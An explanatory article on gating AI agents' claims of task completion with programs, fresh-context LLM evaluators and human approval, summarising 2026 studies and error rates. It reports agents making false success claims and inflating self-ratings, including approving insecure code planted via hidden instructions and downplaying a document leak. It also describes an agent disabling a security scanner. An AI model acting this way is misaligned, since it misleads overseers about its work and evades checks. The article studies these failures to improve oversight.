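# Fresh-context LLM evaluators and human review as gates on agent task completion

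## What it means to accept an agent's work as done

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that carries out a task by calling tools such as a code editor, a browser or a database. It uses each result to choose its next action until it reports that it has finished. That report is often wrong, and a company that acts on a wrong one will close tickets for bugs that are still there or tell customers about refunds that were never sent. Many developers therefore add a completion gate, a procedure that decides whether the system accepts the agent's report before anyone acts on it. A gate may check the result with a program, give it to a second language model that did not see the work in progress, wait for a person's approval, or combine these.

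Nguyen and Tran (2026), in *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime*, trace the idea of gating work to software releases, where a code change advances only after it passes acceptance tests and quality gates. The newer difficulty is that the worker, the AI agent that does the task, can report that it has finished just as fluently whether or not the work succeeded.

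### One bug fix, four separate facts

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing agents, gives the example of a web application that lets in anyone who leaves the password field empty. Suppose a developer gives this bug to an agent. The agent reads the login code, adds a line that rejects empty passwords, runs the project's tests and opens a pull request.

A pull request is a proposal to merge code changes from one branch of a project (a parallel version of its code) into another, usually the main branch from which the team ships. GitHub's *About pull requests* explains that collaborators can comment on the changes line by line, see the results of automated tests, and merge once the changes have the reviews and checks that the project requires. GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, can also work on pull requests. According to GitHub's *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull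 request* (2026), it edits the code in its own cloud environment, checks the result with the project's tests and linter (a program that flags suspect or untidy code), and then uploads it.

When the pull request about the login flaw appears, the developer knows only that the agent has stopped. A program that calls a Claude model receives a stop reason with each response. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists the possible values, which include that the model ended its turn, reached the caller's length limit, or called a tool. No value means "the task is complete". Even a normal end of turn means only that the model had nothing more to write, which is also true when it has just asked the developer a question.

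Whether the agent says it is done is a second fact, and even this can be hard to establish. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 runs in which a content filter at the model's provider crashed the coordinating agent, and the harness (the program that runs the model and relays its tool calls) printed a final answer that no agent had written. A system that treats any final message as the agent's claim to be done would have sent those answers to its gate.

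A genuine claim of completion may also be false. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) calls such a claim a false success when the state of the environment contradicts it. In one example, an airline agent reports that it changed a reservation and issued a $686 refund, but the database has no record of either. False successes made up nearly half of the failures in Advani's airline and retail tasks. The login agent's claim would be a false success if it announced a fix after editing a file that the application no longer loads.

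A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Anthropic's version of the task has one test for an empty password and one for a missing value. A fix could pass both and still let in a user who types a single space. If the project originally had no test for empty passwords, its whole suite passed before the agent changed anything, so passing that suite afterwards is no evidence of a fix. Maintainers may also reject code that passes its tests. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing agent submissions it studied.

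The developer cares about whether the work is right. Wang and colleagues define this by the state of the world at the end of the run. Each task has an outcome predicate *G*, a statement that is true or false of any given state, and the task is complete if *G* holds of the final state *x*<sub>T</sub>. The definition does not consider anything the agent wrote about its work. They also define a stricter standard, policy-compliant completion, which also requires that the agent had authority to take every action it took and that the task's standing constraints held. An agent that switches off the project's security scanner in order to close the login hole meets the first standard but fails the second.

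Nguyen and Tran use "completion" to mean a status that a gate confers, whereas Wang and colleagues use it to mean a fact about the world that holds or fails to hold whatever the gate decides. In Nguyen and Tran's design for a system of several agents, the worker executes the task and then files a claim, a formal statement that the work may now meet its goal. Acceptance is a separate decision that this claim passes the system's requirements, and completion is what outsiders see as a result. The worker may propose completion but cannot grant it. A gate's error rates measure how often it accepts work that is incomplete in Wang and colleagues' sense or rejects work that is complete.

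### What a run leaves behind

A gate can draw on two sources of evidence about a run, the transcript and the environment state. The transcript records the worker's messages, tool calls and tool results. The environment state is what the files, databases and applications contain afterwards. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent's transcript may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. In the login case, the transcript contains the agent's remark that it has closed the hole, while the environment state is the code on the branch and what the application does when someone submits an empty password.

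A language model judging an agent's work can use only the text in its context window, which holds a limited number of tokens (words or fragments of words), including those the model writes itself. Over a long task, the window fills with instructions, plans, file contents and the worker's own reasoning. It can run out in the middle of a response, and Anthropic advises developers to treat such a response as cut off. If the worker's session also serves as the judge, it still contains all this material, including every reason the worker gave itself for thinking the fix correct. A fresh context is a new model session without that conversation. It contains only what the gate's designer puts there, such as the bug report and the changed lines of code.

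### Programs, models and people as judges

Anthropic sorts the available checks by who or what performs them: code, a model or a human being.

A deterministic check is a program that gives the same verdict on the same state every time, such as a test suite or a database query. For the login flaw, a query could search the security log for an entry showing that the application blocked an attempt with an empty password. Such checks run quickly and use little compute, and anyone can repeat them. But someone has to foresee what a correct result looks like, so a valid solution in an unexpected form may fail.

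An evaluator is a language model that judges the work, also called a judge, grader, reviewer or verifier in the literature. It usually works from a rubric, a written list of criteria the work must meet. In one example from Anthropic, an agent writes a one-page brief on the economics of fast charging for electric cars. A separate grader fetches every page the brief cites, searches it for the quoted words, considers whether the quotation supports the claim, and scores the brief's coverage against a seven-item checklist. A rubric for the login fix might cover whether the change stays within the login code and whether another programmer could follow it. A test suite can't settle the second criterion. An evaluator is more flexible, but it may return different verdicts on the same work, and a vague rubric makes that worse.

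Human sign-off means that the system does not accept the work until a named person approves it. A GitHub project can require a set number of approvals before anyone merges a pull request. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the approval of the person who asked Copilot for a pull request does not count towards that number, and another reviewer has to approve the change. People are the slowest and most expensive check. Anthropic advises using deterministic checks wherever possible, models where the task needs them, and people sparingly.

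### Counting a gate's mistakes

Any gate accepts or rejects work that is either right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. For example, a worker might finish 100 tasks, 70 of them right and 30 wrong, and the gate might accept 63 of the right ones and 6 of the wrong ones.

| | Gate accepts | Gate rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Work is right** | 63 | 7 (false rejections) | 70 |
| **Work is wrong** | 6 (false acceptances) | 24 | 30 |
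| **Total** | 69 | 31 | 100 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of incorrect work that the gate accepts, here 6 out of 30, or 20%. The false rejection rate is the share of correct work that it rejects, here 7 out of 70, or 10%. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) gives examples of both from phone apps. Evaluators accept failed work because the final screen resembles the intended one, because they overlook an unfinished part of the task, or because they miss a condition such as "cheapest". They reject good work when the change leaves no visible trace, as when an item is deleted from a database.

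Many papers call a false acceptance a false positive, but the term's meaning depends on what a study is designed to detect. Advani trains programs to detect false success, so in that study a false positive is good work wrongly flagged as a failure.

The gate in the table reaches the correct verdict on 63 + 24 = 87 tasks, an accuracy of 87%. Accepting every result without a gate would already be 70% accurate, because the worker was right 70% of the time. Accuracy also doesn't show how many accepted results are wrong, which matters most to whoever receives the work. Here, 6 of the 69 accepted results are wrong, or 8.7%. Other gates could have the same accuracy but make very different mistakes.

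| Gate | Right work accepted (of 70) | Wrong work accepted (of 30) | Accuracy | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Wrong share of accepted work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate above | 63 | 6 | 87% | 20% | 10% | 8.7% |
| Lenient gate | 70 | 13 | 87% | 43% | 0% | 15.7% |
| Strict gate | 57 | 0 | 87% | 0% | 19% | 0% |
| Accepts everything | 70 | 30 | 70% | 100% | 0% | 30% |

Most teams fixing a security hole would choose the strict gate and accept having to redo 13 good fixes. The lenient gate may be the better choice for first drafts that an editor will read anyway.

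Accuracy also shifts with the quality of the worker, even if the gate stays the same. Let *p* be the share of work that is right, *a* the false acceptance rate and *r* the false rejection rate. The wrong share of accepted work is then

(1 − *p*)*a* / [(1 − *p*)*a* + *p*(1 − *r*)].

With *p* = 0.7, *a* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.1, this gives 0.06 / 0.69, the 8.7% from before. If the worker is right only 30% of the time, the same gate's accuracy falls slightly, to 83%, but the share of accepted work that is wrong rises to 34%. If the worker is right 95% of the time, the gate's accuracy is 89.5%, lower than the 95% from accepting everything. The gate is still useful in that case because it cuts the share of accepted work that is wrong from 5% to about 1.2%. These calculations assume that *a* and *r* stay the same when the worker changes. They may not, because a better worker's remaining mistakes could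 well be the hardest to spot.

Some evaluators return a score instead of a yes or no. Others return a verdict with a confidence, which a researcher can turn into a score. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that an evaluator scores a randomly chosen piece of correct work above a randomly chosen piece of incorrect work. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC does not depend on how often the worker is right, which makes it useful for research. But a gate needs a score threshold, and AUROC alone does not determine how much incorrect work will pass it.

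### Whose verdict counts as correct

These figures all depend on knowing which 70 tasks were right. Researchers score an evaluator against verdicts they treat as correct, called the ground truth, and they have to choose where those verdicts come from. Advani uses the verdicts of software in tau2-bench, the benchmark that supplies the customer-service tasks. It compares the final environment state with the state that the task specifies. For tasks in desktop software, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenComputer*, instead had people judge 120 completed runs and scored both a program and an LLM evaluator against those human verdicts.

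The choice of ground truth limits what a study can find. If the ground truth is a program, the program's error rate is zero by definition, and an evaluator that correctly disagrees with it is marked wrong. If the ground truth is wrong on 5 of 100 tasks, a perfect evaluator will score 95%, and the study will count the other 5 points as the evaluator's mistakes. Anthropic reports that one of its models found a loophole in an airline's policy during a tau2-bench task. The benchmark recorded a failure, although Anthropic thought the customer got a better result.

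Human verdicts can be wrong too. METR showed maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divides its agents' scores by that figure to adjust for the noise. This is a sensible correction for an average, but it doesn't show which individual verdicts were wrong.

Ground truth also affects the choice of tasks. Wei and colleagues left 17 tasks out of their benchmark because a program could not fully verify them. In a drawing application, for example, it can be hard to tell from the file alone whether an arrow connects two particular boxes. Anthropic recommends using only tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. The login flaw probably meets that standard, but a request to make the login code easier to read probably does not. A false acceptance rate for such work means little unless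 the reader also knows who judged it.

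## How a completion gate runs, from claim to acceptance

A gate that combines programs, a model and a person has seven steps. The developer with the login flaw could run them like this:

1. Before the worker starts, someone turns the bug report into written criteria and states how to check each one. The result might be that a login with an empty, missing or blank password fails, that the existing tests still pass, and that the change touches only the login code. Without this step the evaluator has to infer the standard from the finished work, and the worker's own choices end up setting it.

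2. The worker works from those criteria and then claims completion. Its claim names one exact version of the code. Without such a claim, a gate can't tell a finished fix from a crash, a question or a half-done job.

3. Deterministic checks run on that version. They take in the code and the state of the application, and they return a pass or fail with a log. If the designer leaves them out, a model has to judge matters that a program could have settled, and the team pays it to read code that may not even run.

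4. An evaluator in a fresh context judges what the programs could not. It receives the criteria, the changed code, the logs and perhaps a running copy of the application, but not the worker's conversation. It returns pass or fail for each criterion, with reasons. Without it, nobody examines criteria such as readability until a person looks.

5. A failure at either check goes back to the worker with the reasons. The worker submits a new version, which starts again at the deterministic checks. After a set number of rounds the task goes to a person as unfinished. If failures never go back, one small omission ends the task. Without the cap, a worker that can't meet a criterion keeps spending money, and every new attempt gives wrong work another chance to get through.

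6. A named person receives the version, the criteria, the verdicts and a list of what nobody checked, and approves or refuses the work. If the team skips this, nobody with authority over the project has agreed to the change, and nobody has asked whether the criteria were the right ones.

7. Any later change to the work voids the approval. A program compares the approved version with the current one, and if they differ, the new version returns to the checks. If approvals survive edits, the team can ship code that nobody approved.

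Published systems implement some of these steps, and several leave out the person's approval.

### Criteria fixed in advance

Vague criteria can disable a gate without anyone noticing. Nowicki and Bhat (2026), in *Outcomes*, a tutorial for one of Anthropic's agent products, warn that a grader will approve everything by default. Suppose the rubric for the brief on fast charging requires only that the brief cover demand charges, the fees that utilities base on peak power use. The grader can find a paragraph on these charges and pass the brief without opening any sources. Nowicki and Bhat's rubric requires a figure in dollars per kilowatt or a share of operating cost. They also advise designers to describe what counts as proof instead of prescribing a command, because if the command is unavailable, the check is skipped without warning.

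In March 2026 an engineer at Anthropic described a system in which the worker and the evaluator agree on the criteria. A planner agent expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. The worker, called the generator, then builds one feature at a time in sprints. Before each sprint, the generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two exchange files until they agree on a contract. The contract for one sprint, on the level editor of a game-making program, had 27 criteria.

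After the sprint, the evaluator uses Playwright, a tool that controls a web browser, to click through the application as a user would. It also tests the server and the database. It then grades product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. Each criterion has a minimum grade, and falling below any of them fails the sprint, so good visual design can't make up for a broken feature.

The engineer gave this system and a single agent the same request for a game maker. In the single agent's version, characters appeared on screen but nothing responded to the player's input. The full system produced a playable game but cost over 20 times as much. The comparison doesn't isolate the evaluator's contribution, because the planner had also expanded the request to 16 features over ten sprints, well beyond what the single agent attempted.

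In early runs, the evaluator found real faults, judged them unimportant, and approved the work anyway. It also tested superficially. The engineer read its logs, looked for verdicts a person would not have reached, and rewrote its instructions. After several rounds of this, bugs in deeply nested features still got through.

Criteria also change what the worker produces. In an earlier experiment with web page design, the engineer gave the same criteria to the generator and the evaluator. Even before any feedback from the evaluator, the first drafts were better than drafts made without criteria. The phrase "museum quality" pushed the designs towards one look. The evaluator's scores generally rose over 5 to 15 rounds, but the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last one, which a gate that keeps only the final version would have discarded.

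The first version of the coding system ran on Claude Opus 4.5. When the stronger Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer dropped the sprints and moved the evaluator to the end of the run. On tasks that the new model handled reliably alone, the evaluator became unnecessary overhead, presumably because there were few errors left to catch. It still helped on harder work. When the engineer asked for a browser-based music studio, the evaluator reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and, a round later, that the record button captured no sound. That build took about four hours and cost $124. This evidence comes from one engineer, who described a few runs and didn't say how often the evaluator was right.

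### What Anthropic's evaluators read

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has two ways to keep a session from ending too early. A Stop hook is a check that runs whenever Claude finishes responding. With the /goal command, a model decides after each turn whether a condition set by the user has been met. Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosting service for agents, has a third mechanism called outcomes, in which a grader applies a rubric to the finished work. The three mechanisms give the judge very different material to evaluate.

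| | Stop hook that runs a script | /goal | Outcomes grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who judges** | A program | A small, fast model | A model of the same kind as the worker |
| **What the judge starts with** | Data about the session | The condition and the conversation so far | The rubric and the work |
| **Can it inspect the work itself?** | Yes | No | Yes, with the worker's tools |
| **Fresh context?** | Does not apply | No | Yes |
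| **When the loop gives up** | After 8 blocks in a row with no tool call | After several turns with no tool call, or at a limit the user writes into the condition | After 3 rounds by default, 20 at most |

Anthropic's documentation for /goal calls the judge "a fresh model". The judge is separate from the worker, but its context isn't fresh, because it contains the conversation in which Claude did the work. The judge returns one of three verdicts, each with a short reason: the condition is met, not yet met, or impossible to meet. If the condition is not yet met, Claude starts another turn with the reason as guidance.

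The judge can't run commands or open files, so Anthropic advises users to choose conditions that Claude's own output can demonstrate. "All tests pass" works if Claude runs the tests, because the result then appears in the conversation. If the login agent edited a file that the application no longer loads, the conversation may contain no sign of the mistake.

A user can limit a goal by adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns", which the evaluator judges as part of the condition. A goal can therefore count as met because 20 turns have passed, and Claude Code then records it as achieved. Anyone who treats that record as acceptance should check whether the goal met the task condition or only reached the turn limit.

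/goal is a packaged form of a Stop hook that uses a model to make the decision. The deterministic variant runs a script, and Anthropic's guide to hooks recommends script hooks for production work over an experimental type that sends a second agent to inspect the files. A script reports its verdict through its exit code, the number a program returns when it ends. Code 2 keeps Claude working and passes on the script's error message, while 0 does not block Claude from stopping. For most events, any other code is treated as a hook malfunction and lets the action proceed, unless the developer has configured failures to block. Test programs commonly exit with 1 when a test fails, so a hook that only runs the test suite could detect the login flaw and still let the agent stop, unless the script changes that code to 2.

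When a Stop hook reaches its limit of eight blocks, Claude Code overrides it and ends the turn with a warning. The work has still failed the check, but a pipeline that treats the end of the session as completion would accept it.

Anthropic's *Define outcomes* requires the developer to supply a rubric, which the outcomes grader applies in a fresh, separate context window so that the worker's choices don't influence the grader. According to Nowicki and Bhat, the platform creates a new grader after every attempt, and each one rechecks all of the work. A criterion that passed in one round can therefore fail in the next if the revision broke something. If the task description and the rubric contradict each other, the loop ends early with the result "failed".

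Nowicki and Bhat publish a full run on the fast-charging brief. The first draft adequately covered five of the seven topics. It discussed demand charges without giving a figure, and it took the net loss of EVgo, a charging company, from a news site. The rubric required the loss to come from EVgo's 10-K or 10-Q, the annual and quarterly reports it files with the US securities regulator. The second draft instead cited a press release attached to another kind of filing on the regulator's website, and the grader rejected it. The third draft passed 13 minutes after the run started.

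The final brief still has a flaw that the grader missed. To support its claim about EVgo's loss, the worker quotes only a table's title and column headings, which don't include the loss. The rubric requires each quoted passage to support the claim it accompanies, so on a strict reading the published demonstration ends in a false acceptance.

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that agents working with outcomes had success rates up to 10 points higher than agents in an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. In the company's internal benchmarks, success rose by 8.4% for Word files and 10.1% for PowerPoint files. These figures measure the whole cycle of grading and revision, so the grader's own error rates can't be calculated from them.

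Other toolkits for building agents, such as LangGraph and Google's Agent Development Kit, also allow a separate judge, but VentureBeat reports that developers have to write the critic and the stopping rule themselves. Sean Brownell of the software company Sprinklr told VentureBeat that such loops work best when the end state can be verified, and that a person's decision matters far more when a task needs design judgement.

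### Two measured designs

In *StateAct*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) counted the verdicts of a completion gate that uses a fresh context. Their worker agent carries out long tasks in desktop software, mostly by writing code that reads and changes files directly. When it says it has finished, a new session receives the original wording of the task and access to the machine, with file editing blocked. This evaluator must find the deliverable itself and may not rely on a side file the worker created. If it rejects the work, the worker has up to three rounds to fix the fault. In one case the worker was supposed to import 14 events into a calendar, but the evaluator found only 8 in the calendar's own storage.

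Of the benchmark's 108 tasks, 105 reached the gate. The gate's final verdicts are below, where "wrong" means the benchmark gave less than full marks.

| | Gate accepts | Gate rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Work is right** | 28 | 1 | 29 |
| **Work is wrong** | 68 | 8 | 76 |

The gate's false rejection rate was 3% and its false acceptance rate was 89%. It barely reduced the share of wrong work, from 72% of what it received to 71% of what it accepted.

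The gate may still have been useful, because its rejections led the worker to redo 28 tasks, 6 of which ended up correct. Without it, full successes fell from 26.9% to 23.1%, a difference of about four tasks that could partly be chance.

Yang and colleagues attribute the high false acceptance rate to the kind of error involved. Their evaluator can notice structural faults, such as a file that is missing, unsaved or in the wrong place. But if the worker misread a source and entered a wrong figure, an evaluator that misreads the source in the same way arrives at the same figure. This explanation is incomplete, since 14 of the accepted failures had structural faults, which the gate was meant to catch.

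Results on coding tasks are more encouraging. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 17 ways of organising checks. They ran seven coding models on parts of two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug fixes in real software projects. They use "completion gate" more narrowly, to mean a message that interrupts a worker as it tries to finish and tells it to check its own work or carry on. They compared these messages with a separate critic, which starts its own session, tests the work and returns findings for the worker to act on.

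| | Change in success, Terminal-Bench | Change in success, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| **Worker told to check again or continue** | +0.7 to +6.0 points | −0.5 to +6.2 points |
| **Separate critic** | +5.9 to +9.5 points | +3.9 to +6.6 points |

The ranges cover the averages of the different designs, and individual models varied much more. For example, one of the self-checking messages lowered DeepSeek V4-Flash's success on Terminal-Bench by 10.7 points. Two of the four critic designs also showed the critic the worker's transcript, so only the other two had a strictly fresh context.

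The critic was also cheap. Including the worker's revisions, it raised the total cost by 13–25% on Terminal-Bench and by at most 4% on SWE-bench, whereas messages that rejected the worker's claim raised it by about half or more. The increase was twentyfold in the Anthropic engineer's system, probably because its planner made the task much bigger, while Zhang and colleagues kept each task the same size. Their study measures how often the worker finally succeeds, but not how much wrong work the critic let through.

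### Proposing completion without granting it

In the design by Nguyen and Tran, the rule that the worker may propose completion but not grant it takes the form of eleven conditions. The system accepts a claim *c* only if all of them hold:

Accept(*c*) = φ<sub>1</sub> ∧ φ<sub>2</sub> ∧ … ∧ φ<sub>11</sub>

Acceptance requires, among other things, that the work is claimed as done rather than partly done, that verification has run in the required mode, that the evidence meets a set minimum, and that the record names an owner and an accountable party. Any unresolved blocker, unaddressed serious warning or veto prevents acceptance.

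The rule fails closed, so a missing or unclear item counts against the claim. Claude Code's script hooks usually fail open by default, letting the agent proceed if a hook malfunctions. Nguyen and Tran also forbid the verifier from editing the work. If it quietly repaired a faulty patch and then passed it, readers of the log could no longer tell checking from repair. A blocked claim can return to the gate only after someone has recorded the fault, the next action and the person or agent responsible for it.

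Nguyen and Tran report that 1,791 of 1,800 verification events with a known outcome, or 99.5%, ended in success. They warn that this figure counts events and does not measure reliability. Only 17 of the 1,801 recorded events came from production use, and one task can generate several events. Nobody independently judged whether the accepted work was right, so the gate's false acceptance rate is unknown. A second, rule-based checker ran alongside the gate in an advisory role and marked 518 cases as blocked or risky. It was correct in 2, and Nguyen and Tran did not give it power over acceptance.

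*Task-State Governance* (2026) applies the same separation to agents that operate applications through the screen. A verifier that shares none of the worker's reasoning or instructions examines new screenshots for evidence that the worker made the requested change, because otherwise a worker could claim success for a setting that was already correct. It also confirms that fields the worker should have left alone still show the same values, which would catch damage that a test of the requested change alone would miss. But Yang and colleagues point out that screenshots are limited evidence, because a spreadsheet can display the same total whether the cell contains a formula or a typed number.

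### Sign-off, the completion record and expiry

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests that an auditing agent, a certified human expert or a panel could verify the finished work. In one version, several agents judge it, and those who reach the majority verdict share a reward. The party that delegated the task then issues a digitally signed certificate stating which agent completed which task, when, and to what specification. A limited search found no published system with measured results that requires both several evaluator votes and a person's sign-off, so the error rates of that combination are an open question.

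Dotta (2026), in *What Does Done Even Mean?*, describes a system with explicit approval but gives no measurements. Dotta created Paperclip, an open-source platform for coordinating agents, where users can assign reviewers and approvers to each task and where human approvals leave an audit trail. He warns that if people must sign off everything at high volume, the result is "verification theater". He also recommends replacing the single "done" mark on a task with a record of what the claim covers. For the login fix, the record could look like this:

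| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Artifact** | The pull request, at one exact version of the code |
| **Scope** | Ready to merge; nobody has assessed deployment |
| **Standard** | Logins with empty, missing or blank passwords fail; existing tests pass; only login code changes |
| **Evidence** | Log of the gate's own test run; a verdict with reasons for each criterion |
| **Verifier** | An evaluator in a fresh context, second round |
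| **Sign-off** | The maintainer's name and the date |
| **Remaining risk** | Nobody has tried the login page of the mobile app |
| **Next action** | The maintainer merges the change |

The record should also state where each piece of evidence came from, since a worker's remark that the tests passed is weaker evidence than a log from the gate's own run. Nguyen and Tran require the evidence record to list what is missing as well as what is present. They also forbid the system from writing the claim after the answer has gone out. The outcomes grader leaves a simpler record after each round, with the result, an explanation, the round number and the tokens used. This record has no entry for a person's approval.

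With the exact version on record, a program can cancel the approval if the files change. It can store a hash of the approved files, a short code computed from their contents that changes with practically any edit, and compute it again just before the merge. If the worker tidies a comment after sign-off, the hashes differ and the approval lapses. People will find it tedious to approve the login fix twice because of a comment. A team could require only a rerun of the tests after trivial edits, but it would then depend on some other check to identify those edits.

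An approval can also go out of date while the code stays the same. Nguyen and Tran's gate withholds acceptance while the agreed facts behind a task are stale, and once a mismatch appears, the system is not allowed to combine old records with new ones. Suppose the maintainer approves the login fix, then a second report shows the same flaw on the password-reset page and the team extends the criteria to cover it. The hash still matches, but the maintainer approved the code under the old criteria.

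## What a fresh context removes, and what a different model adds

Moving the evaluation to a new session can change three things about the evaluator. It no longer has the conversation in which the worker did the job, it may not know who wrote the work, and it may be a different model. Designers often change all three at once, for example by sending a finished patch to another company's model, and then can't tell which change helped. The developer with the login flaw could vary them separately:

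| Arrangement | Has the worker's conversation? | Knows who wrote the fix? | Different model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the worker, in its own session, to rate its fix | Yes | Yes, by implication | No |
| Give the fix to a new session of the same model | No | No | No |
| Do the same, but add that the model wrote it | No | Yes | No |
| Give the fix to another model | No | No | Yes |
| Give another model the fix and the worker's conversation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

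### The same patch in three places

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compares how models rate a patch in three settings. In the same-turn version, the model writes the patch and rates it within one response. In the later-turn version, the patch appears as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asks for a rating. In the baseline version, a user's message at the start of a new session contains the patch and the description of the bug.

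A model has self-attribution bias if it rates the same work more favourably in its own turn than in a new session. Khullar and colleagues tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. All ten showed the bias in at least one setting, but not all showed it in every setting.

For code, the models wrote patches for bugs from SWE-bench, and the projects' own tests determined which patches were correct. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in a new session, 0.92 in the later turn and 0.89 in the same turn. This means the chance that it would rank a wrong patch above a right one was about 1 in 100, 8 in 100 and 11 in 100, respectively. Most of the inflation was in the ratings of wrong patches, which a gate is meant to stop.

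The researchers also tested whether the model would approve insecure code. They hid comments in source files that looked like a maintainer's instructions and told the model to write insecure code. They kept the patches in which the model had obeyed and asked whether to approve them. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve a patch presented as its own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new session, but 0 after it had leaked the document. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

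Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before it rated harmful code, and found that more reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias. They tested this with only one model in one setting.

The bias is also easy to miss in testing. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 even when the patches appeared as its own earlier messages. Developers often test a review prompt on patches from other sources. A self-review prompt can look as good as a new session in that test, then do worse once the worker rates its own patches. Self-review is tempting because a follow-up question in the same session reuses computation the system has already done.

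The direction of this result is more trustworthy than the exact figure of 0.99, because the models received the relevant files and wrote each patch in a single step. Khullar and colleagues did not study long, multi-turn sessions. In StateAct, where the work was long and the evaluator also had a fresh context, the gate accepted 89% of the wrong work.

### A second look at the robot's last pictures

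*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng et al., 2026) tested a fresh judge on long tasks with newer models. Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex running GPT-6 Astra, controlled simulated robot arms in 30 tasks, such as standing up a row of dominoes. Each agent had to decide for itself when it had finished, and a program then checked its claim against the recorded positions of the objects. The program found that 26.0% of Claude Code's completion claims and 21.8% of Codex's were false.

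Afterwards, the researchers gave a new session of GPT-6 Astra the instruction, a hint, and the last camera images that the agent had received before it claimed to be done. The judge saw nothing that the worker had not already seen. These are its results on 23 of the tasks:

| | Claude Code's claims | Codex's claims |
|---|---|---|
| **False claims the judge recognised** | 70.2% | 80.9% |
| **True completions the judge confirmed** | 95.4% | 98.7% |
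| **False acceptance rate** | 29.8% | 19.1% |
| **False rejection rate** | 4.6% | 1.3% |

In one run, Codex reported that it had placed four upright dominoes and that one of them had fallen over, but it still claimed the task was complete. The same model in a new session identified the fallen domino as a break in the chain and marked the run as failed.

Bai and colleagues left seven tasks out of these error rates, so the rates don't apply to every claim. On six of those tasks the judge rejected many true completions, so leaving them out accounts for some of the low false rejection rate. On the seventh, folding a T-shirt, neither agent had succeeded. If the rates did apply to every claim, a gate with this judge would cut the share of accepted work that is wrong from 26.0% to about 10% for Claude Code, and from 21.8% to about 5% for Codex.

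Codex and its judge were the same model, so a change of model can't explain the judge's success on Codex's claims. The change of context may not fully explain it either. Codex made 92.1% of its false claims without looking at the scene again, and Claude Code made 69.7% of its false claims that way, whereas the judge's only task was to look. Bai and colleagues didn't stop the worker in its own session and ask it to examine the same pictures, so some of the improvement could come simply from being asked.

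They did try having a program check each grasp and placement during the run and report failures to the agent. Without these reports, 16 of 60 runs failed, and the agent claimed completion in 14 of those. With the reports, 16 runs also failed, and the agent claimed completion in 13. A difference of one run is no evidence of an effect, and a robot can carry out each step correctly and still fail the task.

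### Planted errors and a lost advantage

A new session has a much smaller advantage, and possibly none, when the evaluator's job is to find faults. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 items in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each item then received five planted errors, 150 in all. For instance, one error made a business-day counter include Saturdays. The same model reviewed every item three times under each of four conditions.

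Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines precision (the share of a reviewer's findings that match a planted error) and recall (the share of planted errors that the reviewer finds).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an item has five planted errors, and a reviewer lists four problems, two of which match planted errors. Its precision is 2/4 (50%), its recall is 2/5 (40%), and its F1 is 44%. A reviewer can't get a high F1 by listing everything that might be wrong, because that lowers precision, or by reporting only the most obvious error, because that keeps recall low.

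| Review by Claude Opus 4.6 | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New session, sees only the work** | 28.6% | 31.5% | 27.1% |
| **Same session, first review** | 27.1% | 26.2% | 28.3% |
| **New session, sees the work and the original request** | 23.8% | 27.4% | 21.8% |
| **Same session, second review** | 21.7% | 21.0% | 22.7% |

The first version of the paper, from March 2026, reported a clear advantage for the new session. Song audited the records for *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), an October paper that reuses the data. In one of the three runs of same-session reviews, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so Song could not confirm that they were a model's unedited output. Removing that run raised the same-session F1 from 24.5% to 27.1%. The new session's remaining lead of 1.5 points is not statistically significant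 (p = 0.26). If the two kinds of review were equally good, a gap at least this large would still appear about a quarter of the time.

The March version had also tested only the first run for significance. The new session scored 37.2% in that run, but 25.0% and 23.7% in the next two. The corrected version reports all of this.

The evidence was stronger for the comparison with a second review in the same session (28.6% against 21.7%, p = 0.004). Even here, context may not be the only cause of the difference. For the second review, Song instructed the model to concentrate on parts it had not mentioned before, which makes weaker findings more likely.

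Other differences make both comparisons hard to interpret. Only the reviewer in the old session saw the original request. Many of the new-session reviews were in English and the others in Korean. The program that matched findings to planted errors looked for Korean keywords, so it may have missed correct findings in English. It also counted a real but unplanted fault as a false alarm. Song is the only author of both papers and notes that the first has not had peer review. The same-model reviews survive only as transcribed records, without the model's raw output.

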